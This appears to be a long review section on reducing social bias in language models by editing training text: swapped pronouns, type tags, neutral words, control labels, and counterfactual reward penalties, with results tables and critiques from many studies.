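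Adding "they" as a third option is harder than adding a third religion. The verb often has to change, as when "she works" becomes "they work", and it may become unclear who the pronoun refers to. In "The doctor told the nurses that she was late", "she" refers to the doctor, but in "they were late", "they" could refer to the nurses. Qian and colleagues put non-binary people and people of unspecified gender in one category because "they" usually doesn't distinguish between them. In one of their rewrites, a character has a dagger "pressed against their throat", and only the singular "throat" shows that this is one person. Some of their crowdworkers used newer pronouns such as "xe" and "ze", which avoid the confusion with the plural but are rare in ordinary text.

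Type tags seem to suit non-binary people better, because a man, a woman and a non-binary person all become PERSON. But this depends on how the script handles "they". If it tags every "they", it also tags plurals, so "The nurses said they were tired" becomes "The nurses said PERSON were tired". If it leaves "they" alone, non-binary people may be the only individuals whose pronouns remain in the corpus, which would make them stand out more than before.

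Moslemi and Zouaq replace "Mr" and "Ms" with the tag MX, which resembles "Mx", a title that some non-binary people use. The tagged text uses MX for everyone, so a model can't learn from it that the title indicates anything about gender. RoBERTa is also case-sensitive and may learn little about "Mx" from seeing "MX". Like PERSON, the tag hides differences between people in the training text, but it adds no examples of non-binary people at work or at home.

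Few of the usual tests would detect any of this. Qian and colleagues report a single gender score for each benchmark, with no separate figure for non-binary people. The gender items in StereoSet cover only men and women, so a model could get the ideal score of 50 on them no matter how it treated anyone else.

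## Editing the text used for pretraining

Most of the experiments so far edited text for a model that had already finished pretraining, so the new text had to undo what the model had learned. Editing the pretraining text avoids this problem and could benefit every program later built on the model. Cohen and colleagues had already found that, for facts, an early edit has a much larger effect than a late one.

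Few researchers have edited pretraining text to reduce social bias, mainly because pretraining takes so much computation. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) estimate in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* that pretraining a model like BERT once takes over 500 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour). Generative models need far more. The table includes three sizes of Pythia, a family of open generative models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues built for research on how training works (*Pythia*, 2023).

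| Model | Training text | GPU-hours for one run |
|---|---|---|
| Small stand-in for BERT | 100 million words | about 30 |
| BERT | about 3 billion tokens | over 500 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | 300 billion tokens | 7,120 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | 300 billion tokens | 33,500 |
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 300 billion tokens | 72,300 |

The first OLMo 7B model was trained on about eight times as much text as the Pythia models. Testing an edit to the pretraining text requires at least two training runs, one with the edit and one without.

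### Swapped text from the start

In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020), Webster, Wang and colleagues at Google pretrained BERT-large and ALBERT-large from scratch using counterfactual data augmentation (CDA). They took the sentences from English Wikipedia and the word pairs from Zhao and colleagues. They also duplicated the sentences without gendered words, so that sentences about people didn't become a larger share of the text.

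Three of the four measures of the result relate a model's behavior to the proportion of women in each job. The first, a coreference test, correlates that proportion with how readily the model links "she" to the job. The second uses a model trained to rate how similar two sentences are. The model compares "A nurse is walking" with "A man is walking" and with "A woman is walking", and the difference between the two ratings is correlated with the proportion of women in the job. The third uses Bias in Bios and gives the slope of the line relating the gap in true positive rates to the proportion of women in an occupation. A slope of 0.29 means the gap rises by 2.9 points for every 10-point increase in the percentage of women.

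The fourth, DisCo, counts the completions that depend significantly on gender when the model fills in sentences such as "Maria studied ___ at college". One version uses first names and the other nouns such as "the poetess". A score of zero is ideal on all these measures.

| Measure | BERT, public | BERT, swapped text | ALBERT, public | ALBERT, swapped text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
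| Sentence similarity | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Bias in Bios | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| DisCo, nouns | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DisCo, names | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.7 |

Performance on the three tasks fell by at most one point. The two correlations improved considerably, but the slope for Bias in Bios, the only one of the four tests that uses real text about real people, got slightly worse in both models. Webster and colleagues suspect errors in the dataset's labels. They also point out that a model with no concept of gender would score zero on the other tests, but could still do worse on one gender's biographies if people describe men and women differently. First names may be another reason, since the biographies are full of them but the word list didn't include them. The DisCo score for names hardly improved either.

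To test whether swapping some names reduces bias for others, researchers continued training BERT-large on text in which they had replaced only names beginning with A to M. When they chose the replacement's gender at random, the DisCo score fell from 3.9 to 1.2 for those names and from 2.5 to 2.0 for names beginning with N to Z, which they had left unchanged. They took this as a sign that swapping weakens the link between a context and gender in general. But replacing names with others of the same gender lowered the score for A to M names to 2.5, about as much as using names of the opposite gender did (2.6). Same-gender replacements don't balance the genders in the text, so much of the improvement may come from mixing up the names or from the extra training.

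Part of the benefit remained after fine-tuning. Gender correlation rose as BERT learned to rate sentence similarity, but it stayed lower in the model pretrained on swapped text than in the public model. This matters to developers who release models for others to adapt, because those users may fine-tune them on unedited text.

Webster and colleagues also trained the public models further on the swapped sentences alone, which took less computation. This changed the scores more, sometimes so much that the model linked jobs to the opposite gender. If 90 per cent of nurses in the original text are women, 90 per cent of those in the swapped copy are men, so a model trained further on only the copy will drift towards the reversed stereotype.

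### Early and late edits over 25 runs

Each of these results comes from a single pretraining run. Pretraining starts from random weights and uses the text in random order, so two runs on the same corpus produce different models. To measure this variation, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues pretrained BERT-base 25 times (*The MultiBERTs*, 2021). On a coreference test of the same kind, the correlation with employment statistics ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across the runs. The fall from 0.37 to 0.25 in BERT-large could therefore easily be due to chance.

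Having so many runs also let them compare early and late edits directly. They trained each of the 25 models for another 50,000 steps on text with swapped pronouns, and pretrained 25 new models on such text for the full two million steps.

| Training | Average gender correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | 0.42 | 62.6% |
| Ordinary text, then swapped text | 0.26 | 62.3% |
| Swapped text from the start | 0.19 | 62.2% |

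Sellam and colleagues compared each model's score before and after the extra training on swapped text, and the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.001). Using swapped text from the start of training lowered the correlation by a further 0.06, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.13).

The uncertainty comes largely from the test, which covers only 60 occupations. Treating these occupations as fixed and allowing only the training runs to vary lowered the p-value to 0.005. So the early edit is very probably better for these 60 jobs, but the result might not hold for others. The new models also had fewer hidden words to predict in each passage (20 instead of 80), which may have affected the comparison.

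The late edit achieved about 70 per cent of the total improvement with 2.5 per cent of the training steps. One full run took about 1,728 hours on TPUs, so the extra steps would take about 43 hours. This is a strong argument against retraining a finished model from scratch. The result is consistent with the placeholder results, because placeholders do little to make a model forget a fact about Barack Obama, whereas swapped pronouns directly contradict what it has learned about nurses.

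### Feminine pronouns late in Pythia's training

Biderman and colleagues saved many intermediate versions of each Pythia model, called checkpoints, and recorded the exact order of the training text, so they could repeat only the last part of pretraining with different pronouns. They replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the last 21 billion tokens, or 7 per cent of the text, and retrained the models from that point to the end. They did this for models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. For the 1.4 billion model, they also did a separate run with the last 21 per cent edited.

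Their version of WinoBias gives the model a sentence, such as one where a mover asks a librarian a question. The model must choose whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian". The score is the proportion of sentences in which it prefers the stereotyped pronoun, so 0.5 means no bias. The edit lowered the score at every model size, and the largest model went from favouring stereotyped pronouns to favouring the opposite ones.

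For CrowS-Pairs, Biderman and colleagues used a revised version of the English gender items that corrects some of the original's faults. Bias again fell at every model size, most clearly in the larger models, which had been more biased to begin with. The researchers suggest that larger models learn the patterns in their training text more thoroughly, so they pick up more bias from ordinary text and change more when that text is edited. They also warn that the CrowS-Pairs scores fluctuated during training and may be unreliable.

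The script replaced words in only one direction, which makes the WinoBias result ambiguous. Suppose the test has 100 sentences in which the stereotyped answer is "him" and 100 in which it is "her", and a model gives the stereotyped answer in 70 of each. Its score is 0.7. If the edit taught the model to answer "her" every time, it would match the stereotype in none of the first set and all of the second, for a perfect score of 0.5. But always answering "her" can't produce a score below 0.5, so the largest model, which did score below 0.5, must have preferred "her" more often for jobs like mover than for jobs like librarian. This is plausible because the script changed far more pronouns near movers.

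The reversal also suggests that the last part of training has a disproportionate influence. If "she" makes up 10 per cent of the pronouns near "mover" in ordinary text and all of them in the last 7 per cent, its overall share is

0.93 × 10 + 0.07 × 100 = 16.3 per cent.

A model that had learned this overall proportion would still strongly favour "he".

The models lost little language ability, doing only slightly worse on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. But LAMBADA doesn't measure whether a model has learned false facts, which the edited text could teach because it refers to every king and father as "she".

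### Pronouns near stereotyped jobs in OLMo 2

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made a much narrower edit to OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They first looked for WinoBias sentence pairs on which a checkpoint was biased, meaning it got only the stereotyped sentence right.

They then searched the text the model was trained on just before that checkpoint for documents that mention the jobs on which it was biased. In documents about male-dominated jobs, they changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones, and in a separate experiment they did the reverse for female-dominated jobs. A grammar program determined whether "his" should become "her" or "hers". They then went back to an earlier checkpoint and trained the model on the edited text.

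| Model and type of job | Steps repeated | Biased sentence pairs | Documents changed | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, male-dominated | 5,500–6,000 | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| 1B, female-dominated | 5,500–6,000 | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| 7B, male-dominated | 2,000–2,150 | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| 7B, female-dominated | 2,000–2,150 | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

This design supports a causal claim better than a comparison of two corpora. Two corpora differ in topics, sources and style as well as pronouns, and any of these could explain a difference in bias. Here, both versions of the model start with the same weights and learning rate and train on the same documents in the same order, so only the pronouns differ, apart from random variation.

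Nadkarni and colleagues got different results even when they repeated the same stretch of training with the same text, which they attribute to the way the work is divided among processors. They therefore trained three times on each version. They also needed to repeat the original text because they had chosen sentence pairs on which the checkpoint's gap in accuracy was 100 points by definition. Some of the checkpoint's errors on those pairs were probably due to chance, so the gap would shrink in a new run even without an edit.

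Models trained on the edited text had a smaller gap than models retrained on the original text in all four cases. The 1B model was more biased than the 7B model, and its bias fell further. The results for the 7B model are less precise because they come from 29 and 18 sentence pairs, so a single answer changes accuracy by about 3 and 6 points, respectively.

The test also avoids the ambiguity in the Pythia experiment. The pronoun is already in the sentence and the model chooses between two jobs, so a general preference for "she" wouldn't improve its score. The edit was still imprecise, because the script changed every pronoun of the chosen gender in a document, whether or not it referred to the person with the job.

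Nadkarni and colleagues stress that finding one cause does not rule out others. In a parallel experiment on facts, they removed documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", from the training data that came just before a model learned it. Accuracy fell, but it remained 31 to 67 points above what the model would have scored by always giving the most common answer. Earlier documents may have supplied part of the knowledge, and the same is probably true of stereotypes.

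The experiment covers 500 training steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one, both early in pretraining, and measures the models immediately after the edited stretch. If recent text has as much influence as the Pythia results suggest, unedited text in the rest of pretraining could restore the stereotype.

### Small models as stand-ins for BERT

Trhlik and colleagues reduced the cost of a full pretraining run by using BabyLMs, models trained on about 100 million words, roughly as many as a child has heard by age 13. The corpus includes transcribed speech to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia, but an automatic classifier labels 3.1 per cent of its sentences as toxic, compared with 0.95 per cent in a reconstruction of BERT's training text. Male terms are twice as common as female ones in the corpus, and 1.4 times as common in BERT's text.

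They first checked whether bias treatments affect a small model the way they affect BERT. They applied several existing methods to both, including further training on swapped text and higher dropout, and compared the changes in bias and language ability. The canonical correlation between the two models was 0.98. This statistic is the strongest correlation that can be found between weighted combinations of two sets of measurements, so it tends to be high when there are few data points. Here there were only about eight, though 0.98 is still hard to get by chance.

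The bias score averages CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and the performance score averages tests of grammar and basic knowledge of the world. Across nine BabyLMs, the two scores correlated at 0.83, so more capable models tended to be more biased. An edit that only makes a model worse at language could therefore seem to make it fairer.

In their experiment with counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), Trhlik and colleagues added a swapped copy of every sentence that contained a gendered term, which made the corpus 59 per cent longer. As a control, they trained another model on a corpus with the same number of randomly chosen duplicates added. Both models learned language more slowly than the untreated model and had similar losses in performance, but swapping clearly curbed the growth of bias, while duplication reduced bias only a little. With longer training, the swapped model nearly caught up with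 the untreated one in language ability. Three further runs with different random seeds gave similar results.

The slower learning probably has little to do with gender. All the models trained for 140,000 steps, which is 20 passes through the original corpus but only about 12.6 through a corpus that is 59 per cent longer. The models given the swapped and duplicated versions were therefore trained fewer times on most of the original sentences.

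The toxicity experiments used the same kind of control:

| Change to the corpus | Bias | Language performance |
|---|---|---|
| Remove toxic and hateful sentences | Clearly lower | Slightly lower |
| Remove as many non-toxic sentences | Smaller reduction | Slightly lower |
| Rewrite toxic sentences with Llama-3.3-70B | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |

Removing toxic sentences therefore reduced bias by more than the loss of text alone would explain. The rewriting result is surprising because rewriting also removed the toxic wording. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that Llama may have added its own biases to the corpus. Another possibility is that the stereotypes remained in politer wording, since they had asked Llama to keep each sentence's meaning.

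Toxicity classifiers can also react to words like "gay", as Dixon and colleagues found, so a filter may remove harmless sentences about minorities. A model trained on less text about a group may then show weaker stereotypes simply because it has learned less about the group. Trhlik and colleagues checked 200 of the flagged sentences and found that the vast majority were toxic, so this is a smaller worry here than it would be with a less accurate filter.

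Finally, they rewrote the corpus with the perturber that Qian and colleagues had used for FairBERTa. This reduced bias more than CDA did and slightly improved language performance, using about 1/800 of the computing of the original experiment. The edits again mostly involved gender, which changed in 79 per cent of the passages, while race changed in only 5.9 per cent. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether rewriting reduces racial bias.

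All these bias scores are intrinsic. BabyLMs don't understand language well enough for more demanding tests, so the experiments can't show whether a fairer score would lead to fairer decisions. The experiments also used masked models, and Trhlik and colleagues say that research on generative models needs a separate stand-in that takes little compute to train. They recommend using BabyLMs to find promising methods, then testing those on larger models.

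### From billions of tokens to trillions

Experiments on models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters show that changing pronouns in the training text before the end of pretraining can reduce bias. The edit had more effect on larger Pythia models but less on the larger OLMo 2 model, perhaps because that model was less biased at the start and was trained on the edited text for fewer steps. Neither result is a good basis for predicting the effect on a model many times larger.

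Editing trillions of tokens is feasible if the edit is simple. A developer who already plans to pretrain a model has to pay extra only for the editing, and counterfactual data substitution (CDS) doesn't lengthen the corpus. But using a language model to rewrite the training text of the first OLMo 7B in passages of 128 tokens, the size used for the BabyLMs, would require about 19 billion rewrites. Nadkarni and colleagues consider anything much more complicated than searching for words impractical for corpora with billions of documents.

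Finding out whether the edit worked would cost more. Results vary between training runs, so comparing one edited model with one unedited model isn't reliable, and Biderman and colleagues estimate that training Pythia with 25 different random seeds would cost about 10 million dollars. Starting both versions from a shared checkpoint avoids much of this variation. Repeating the last 7 per cent of training for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model takes about 2,300 GPU-hours, compared with 33,500 to train a new model.

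The false sentences that swapping creates also matter more in a chatbot than in a classifier, because a chatbot may repeat them to users. None of these gender experiments measured this harm. Editing only documents that mention stereotyped jobs, as in the OLMo 2 experiment, would limit it, but a biography of a real male surgeon would still become false.

Google, a large developer, has documented such edits. Webster and colleagues announced that they would release their models under the name Zari. The largest has 334 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as the 7B version of OLMo 2.

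## Neutral words and control labels in models that write text

Type tags cause few problems in a classifier, which only outputs a category, such as a job. A generative model imitates its training text, so if that text has PERSON in place of every "she" and "he", the model learns to write sentences like "The nurse said that PERSON was tired". Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem for names with a script that can turn each numbered placeholder back into the name it stands for. No script can restore the original word from a tag that stands for everyone, since PERSON doesn't show whether it replaced "she", "he" or "Clara".

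One way to avoid the problem is to use existing neutral words, such as "they" or "firefighter". Another is to leave the text unchanged and add a control label that users of the finished model can set.

### Neutral words in a handful of passages

Thakur, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover*, tried neutral words on a very small scale. They hid the gendered words in each passage of a dataset and compared the probabilities BERT gave to paired words such as "he" and "she". They then edited the 10, 50 or 100 passages with the largest differences and trained BERT to fill in only the edited words. One of these passages describes a new mother, Jessica, who stops working to look after her child.

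They compared three replacements for a word like "he": the fixed word "person", a suitable neutral word such as "they", and a phrase such as "he or she". The values in the ICAT column are calculated from the two scores before it, using the usual formula.

| Passages and replacement | Stereotype score (ideal 50) | Language modelling score (ideal 100) | ICAT (ideal 100) | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
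| Untreated BERT | 60.3 | 84.2 | 66.9 | 57.3 |
| 10 from Wikipedia, "they" | 60.3 | 84.0 | 66.6 | 55.5 |
| 100 from Wikipedia, "they" | 60.8 | 83.6 | 65.5 | 56.5 |
| 10 from Wikipedia, "he or she" | 59.4 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 54.6 |
| 100 from Wikipedia, "he or she" | 58.0 | 78.7 | 66.0 | 54.5 |
| 100 from StereoSet, "person" | 59.5 | 83.3 | 67.5 | 50.6 |

Phrases like "he or she" reduced bias more than single neutral words, but they damaged BERT's language ability more. None of the Wikipedia edits has a better ICAT than the untreated model. The paper's main table gives higher ICAT figures, such as 72.5 for "they" with ten passages, but these don't follow from the language modeling and stereotype scores in the same table. Picking the most biased passages made little difference. With ten passages from StereoSet and phrases like "he or she", the stereotype score was 58.7, compared with 59.0 for ten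 random passages.

The word "person" gave an almost perfect CrowS-Pairs score, but that model also had a perplexity of exactly 1.0, the lowest possible value, which means BERT gave the right word a probability of 1 every time. The right word was always "person", so BERT had probably learned to fill every such gap with it. A generative model that learned the same habit would have the same problem with "person" as with PERSON. The CrowS-Pairs score also combines 43.6 on pairs that express a stereotype with 61.5 on pairs that violate one, so the model preferred the sentence about the advantaged group in about 58 per cent of all pairs.

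The paper's examples are not especially neutral either. In a sentence about someone caring and kind, untreated BERT filled in "she", while the model trained on phrases like "he or she" filled in "he".

### Inclusive nouns and singular "they"

*From Showgirls to Performers* (Bartl and Leavy, 2024) tested a much longer list of neutral words, including on models that write text. Bartl and Leavy searched 200 million tokens of web text for nouns with a gendered beginning or ending, such as "spokesman", "showgirl" and "man-crush". Only about a fifth of these beginnings and endings were feminine. "Businessman" occurred 3,830 times and "businesswoman" 231 times.

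Bartl and Leavy chose a neutral counterpart for each noun by hand, because changing "man" to "person" doesn't always work. "Crewman" became "crew member", "hitman" became "assassin" and "man-crush" became "crush". Including plurals, the list has 692 pairs. They applied this list and an older one of 91 pairs to news, web pages and Wikipedia, and kept only the lines that changed, about 514,000 tokens. In a second version, a program also changed "he" and "she" to singular "they". A sentence about a man who spoke to "newsmen" became "They told reporters at the scene", which no longer shows whether one person spoke or several.

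They fine-tuned GPT-2, Microsoft's generative model PHI-1.5 and the masked model RoBERTa-large on each version for one or three passes. The table shows the results after three passes. RedditBias compares pairs of sentences from the forum Reddit, such as one about a mother devoted to cleaning and the same sentence about a father. Its score is a t-statistic, where a negative value indicates a stereotype and values beyond about ±2 are unlikely to be due to chance. HONEST gives the percentage of completions that contain a hurtful word when the opening is about women and men or about LGBTQ+ people.

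| Model and edit | CrowS-Pairs, gender | RedditBias, gender | RedditBias, LGBTQ+ | HONEST, women and men | HONEST, LGBTQ+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, untreated | 56.9 | −1.28 | −1.65 | 14.0 | 14.6 |
| GPT-2, nouns | 54.6 | −1.54 | −0.81 | 11.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-2, nouns and pronouns | 54.2 | −1.54 | −1.09 | 12.4 | 12.6 |
| PHI-1.5, untreated | 55.7 | −1.83 | −0.34 | 7.9 | 14.2 |
| PHI-1.5, nouns | 51.9 | −2.72 | −2.87 | 8.4 | 13.5 |
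| PHI-1.5, nouns and pronouns | 51.9 | −2.71 | −2.16 | 9.3 | 12.9 |
| RoBERTa, untreated | 60.2 | −0.50 | 1.50 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| RoBERTa, nouns | 52.9 | −1.61 | 0.47 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| RoBERTa, nouns and pronouns | 49.0 | 0.22 | 2.18 | 2.8 | 4.1 |

Bartl and Leavy report an overall reduction in stereotyping, which is true on CrowS-Pairs, where all 12 trained models, including those with a single pass, moved closer to 50. RoBERTa's improvement is large and doesn't come from opposite biases cancelling out. But the RedditBias score for gender got worse in 10 of the 12. PHI-1.5, the newest of the three models, got worse on both RedditBias scores with every edit and number of passes, and it also wrote more hurtful completions about women and men.

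Changing the pronouns as well as the nouns seems to have had mixed results. It produced the CrowS-Pairs scores closest to 50 for GPT-2 and PHI-1.5, though not for RoBERTa. But it also led to more hurtful completions than changing the nouns alone in 9 of 12 comparisons.

Bartl and Leavy did not fine-tune a copy of each model on the same lines without the edits, so some of these changes may come from the further training alone. They also did not count how often the finished models wrote "they" or "chairperson", or test whether the edited text had made the models worse at language.

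### Labels for dialogue

*Queens are Powerful too* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2019) used control labels on LIGHT, a collection of conversations that crowdworkers wrote for characters in a fantasy game. About 73 per cent of the gendered words in LIGHT are male. One character, a wife, says she spends her days cooking and cleaning for her husband, and she talks to a merchant only about her cleaning.

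A script checked each reply against lists of gendered words and gave it one of four labels. F⁺M⁰, for example, means the reply has female words but no male ones. The script added the label to the end of the conversation so far, and the model, a Transformer pretrained on 2.2 billion Reddit comments, learned to write the reply that followed.

Dinan and colleagues compared labels with counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), which added a copy of every dialogue that contained a gendered word, with the gendered words swapped. They also paid crowdworkers to write new characters and 507 new dialogues with gender equality in mind, and trained a final model with all three methods. The table groups the test conversations by the gendered words in the human reply. The last column measures how many words the model's reply shares with the human reply.

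| Model | Gendered words where the human used none | Male share where the human used only male words | Male share where the human used only female words | Male share where the human used both | Word overlap (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 2.37% | 90% | 78% | 80% | 11.42 |
| CDA | 0.88% | 69% | 56% | 58% | 11.62 |
| Control labels | 0.14% | 98% | 3% | 46% | 11.38 |
| All three methods | 0.14% | 98% | 7% | 51% | 11.99 |

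The untreated model mostly used male words, even where the human had used only female ones. In one conversation, its replies identified the speaker first as Abigail and then as the king. CDA made the mix of male and female words more even, but it also cut the number of gendered words by at least half in every group. This is probably because swapping splits a gendered word's probability between its male and female forms. If a model gives "king" a probability of 0.4 and "stranger" 0.3, balancing the text may leave "king" and "queen" with 0.2 each, so "stranger" becomes the most likely word.

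The labelled models matched the human replies far more closely than the CDA model did, but the comparison favoured them. The script took each test label from the human reply, so the labelled models had information about what kind of words to use that the CDA model lacked. A fairer test gives every conversation the same label. When every label was F⁰M⁰, gendered words made up at most 0.24 per cent of the output from the model trained with all three methods, and its overlap with the human replies was 11.61, still slightly above the untreated model's. When every label was F⁺M⁺, the model used male and female words about equally often, but it put them in conversations that didn't need them, and the overlap fell to 9.79.

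People compared conversations with the two models. When the combined model used the neutral label, they found the speaker's gender harder to guess and the model just as engaging. A classifier rated 10.4 per cent of the combined model's replies as offensive, compared with 14.3 per cent for the untreated model and 13.0 per cent for the humans.

The label only reflects words on the lists, which lack "hag" and "wench", both common in LIGHT. A reply about a wench could therefore be labeled neutral. So could a wife's reply about spending all day cooking and cleaning, if it didn't use a listed word such as "husband".

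### Hiding gender or choosing it

A type tag hides a person's gender, whereas a control label teaches the model to recognise gendered text and lets someone ask for it. A control label can therefore preserve the link between gender and occupation, which Dinan and colleagues' word counts can't detect. In the earlier example of 100 nurses and 100 surgeons, 86 per cent of the women were nurses. If the label records only whether a biography uses female or male words, a model that learns this proportion will write about a nurse rather than a surgeon 86 per cent of the time when given the female label. With the tag PERSON, it will do so 50 per cent of the time.

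Combining labels with CDA solves this problem in principle. After swapping, the corpus has 100 female and 100 male biographies for each job, so a model given the female label is equally likely to write about a nurse or a surgeon, and the user can still choose whether the text is about a woman. Dinan and colleagues' combined model works on the same principle, though they measured gendered words and not the jobs that went with them.

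Labels also give control to whoever sets them. The same model wrote almost exclusively male words when every conversation had the label F⁰M⁺. A developer could fix the label at F⁰M⁰ for all users, but the model would then avoid the word "queen" even in a story about a queen.

### Patients who differ only in gender or ethnicity

The other experiments on generative models used fairly general text, such as Parihar and colleagues' swapped news commentary for GPT-2 and Llama, or the pretraining text with changed pronouns for Pythia and OLMo 2. In *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*, Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2025) instead fine-tuned OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o mini on counterfactual medical cases.

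The cases come from a series of difficult diagnostic puzzles in the medical journal *JAMA*. Each has a description of a patient, a question and four possible answers. Benkirane and colleagues removed cases about pregnancy and women's health, where a swap could make the description false. They wrote male, female and gender-neutral versions of the rest, naming one of five ethnicities or none. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on 1,409 examples to choose an answer and another on 4,044 examples to write an explanation. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the first copy was for each group than for the same cases with no gender or no ethnicity.

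| Patients | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Female | +2.49 | −2.49 |
| Male | +0.93 | −3.49 |
| Arab | −0.98 | +5.48 |
| Asian | −3.47 | +2.51 |
| Black | +2.48 | −2.44 |
| Hispanic | −1.49 | +2.51 |
| White | −3.47 | +1.52 |

Benkirane and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reduced gender bias and worsened ethnic bias. The difference between women and men fell from 1.56 points to 1.00, but the model became less accurate for both than for patients of unstated gender. Among the five ethnic groups, the gap between the best and worst results grew from about 6 points to 8, and Black patients went from the best result to the worst.

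The test set had only 96 original cases, so each ethnicity appeared in at most 288 versions, and a difference of 2.5 points is at most seven answers. Many of these changes could be due to chance, but they are still a reason to check every group after an edit, including groups that were equally represented in the training cases.

Benkirane and colleagues scored the explanations for gendered wording, with positive scores for wording that leans feminine and negative scores for wording that leans masculine. For female patients, the median fell from 3.02 to 0.13. Some of this fall may just mean that the model wrote "the patient" more often, because the score also responds to ordinary pronouns. "She is sick" scores 0.22 and "he is sick" scores −0.14, although neither is a stereotype. The results also varied by medical field. The score for dermatology fell from 0.50 to 0.01, but the score for cases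 about interpreting diagnostic tests moved further from zero, from 0.88 to −1.83.

Counterfactual training data can also be one-sided by design. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025), whose models include Llama 3 8B, uses the term counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) for training on StereoSet's anti-stereotypical sentences. This differs from adding a copy with swapped words to the original text, and it risks teaching a model the reverse stereotype.

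### Balanced prompts and a biased reward

Reinforcement learning adds a source of bias that editing the prompts can't remove. In this training, a model writes several answers to each prompt, a second program, the reward model, scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, tested this on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a person is female or male, or Black or White, and trained on the pairs where that difference shouldn't affect the answer.

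Every batch contained both versions of each prompt, so the prompts were as balanced as CDA could make them. Ordinary reinforcement learning still increased the differences between the model's answers to the two versions, partly because the reward model scored the same answer higher when the prompt mentioned a man or a White person.

The reward model may also score different kinds of answer higher for different people. Suppose it gives a warm answer 3 points and a brisk one 1 point when a woman asks for advice, and the reverse when a man does. Training compares each answer only with others to the same prompt, so the language model learns to be warm to women and brisk with men. Answers to women and to men then both average 3 points, so comparing the averages would not reveal the difference in treatment.

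The most successful remedy uses word swapping to make a better comparison. It penalises

L = ½[r(x, y) − r(x, τ(y′))]² + ½[r(x′, y′) − r(x′, τ(y))]²,

where x and x′ are the two prompts, y and y′ are the model's answers to them, r is the average reward and τ swaps the group terms in an answer. In the example, the brisk answers written for men get only 1 point under the woman's prompt, even after the script has changed "he" to "she". Each bracket is therefore 3 − 1 = 2, and L is 4. It would be zero if the model gave both people the same advice.

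Demir and colleagues compared this remedy with three others. One pushed the model to give each next word the same probability under both prompts. It did well on tests with fixed answers, but in longer texts the model inserted phrases about the person's group, and its answers to the two prompts gradually diverged. Another averaged an answer's reward under both prompts, and the model added paragraphs of unrequested commentary about race or gender. The third compared average rewards without swapping the answers, and the answers still differed in substance. The remedy with swapped answers got the best ratings from three language models acting as judges, and its remaining faults were mostly unrequested comments and disclaimers.

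All the remedies kept most of the gain in helpfulness, but they only slowed the growth of bias. The model had treated the two versions of a prompt most alike before reinforcement learning, when its answers were also least helpful.

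## Why bias survives the edit

Nearly every edited model in the earlier experiments kept some of its bias. One reason is that most scripts change only the group terms, but other words carry bias too. Another is that the effect of an edit at one stage of training may not last through the next.

### A tagged biography that still reveals gender

In this invented biography, a script has tagged the group terms: "Dr PERSON studied at Wellesley College and Johns Hopkins. PERSON played softball for the college and now repairs damaged knees." Wellesley is a women's college, and softball at American colleges is mostly a women's sport. Both are proxies, meaning they reveal the surgeon's gender without being group terms.

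Suppose that 15 of every 100 surgeons are women, that Wellesley appears 40 times as often in women's biographies as in men's, and that softball appears ten times as often. If the two clues are independent among people of the same gender, the odds that this surgeon is a woman are

(15/85) × 40 × 10 = 71 to 1,

which is a probability of 98.6 per cent.

Such a clue can bias a classifier that never works out anyone's gender. The earlier example had 100 nurses, 90 of them women, and 100 surgeons, 15 of them women. If a tenth of the women in each job mention a women's college and no men do, the college appears in 9 nurses' biographies and, on average, 1.5 surgeons', so

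P(nurse | women's college) = 9 / (9 + 1.5) = 86 per cent.

That is the same chance that "she" gave before tagging. Swapping doesn't change that chance either. A swapped copy in which Daniel went to Wellesley weakens the link between the college and "she", but the swapped copy of a nurse's biography still has "nurse" as the right answer, so the college predicts nursing as strongly as before. The college does less damage overall than "she" only because far fewer biographies mention it.

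De-Arteaga and colleagues tested how much these clues together reveal by training classifiers to guess gender from scrubbed biographies. They used equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations, so that occupation gave no clue to gender. A simple classifier that records only which words appear was right 65.5 per cent of the time and a neural network 68.2 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The network relied most on "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". A longer list of group terms would cover these five, but so many other words correlate with gender that the researchers considered it unfeasible to delete them all.

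Scrubbing narrowed the gaps in true positive rates between men and women, but the gaps in some occupations remained very large. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell only from 0.82–0.86 to 0.71–0.74. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare scrubbing to the curtain at a blind orchestra audition, where the sound of a candidate's shoes can still reveal their gender.

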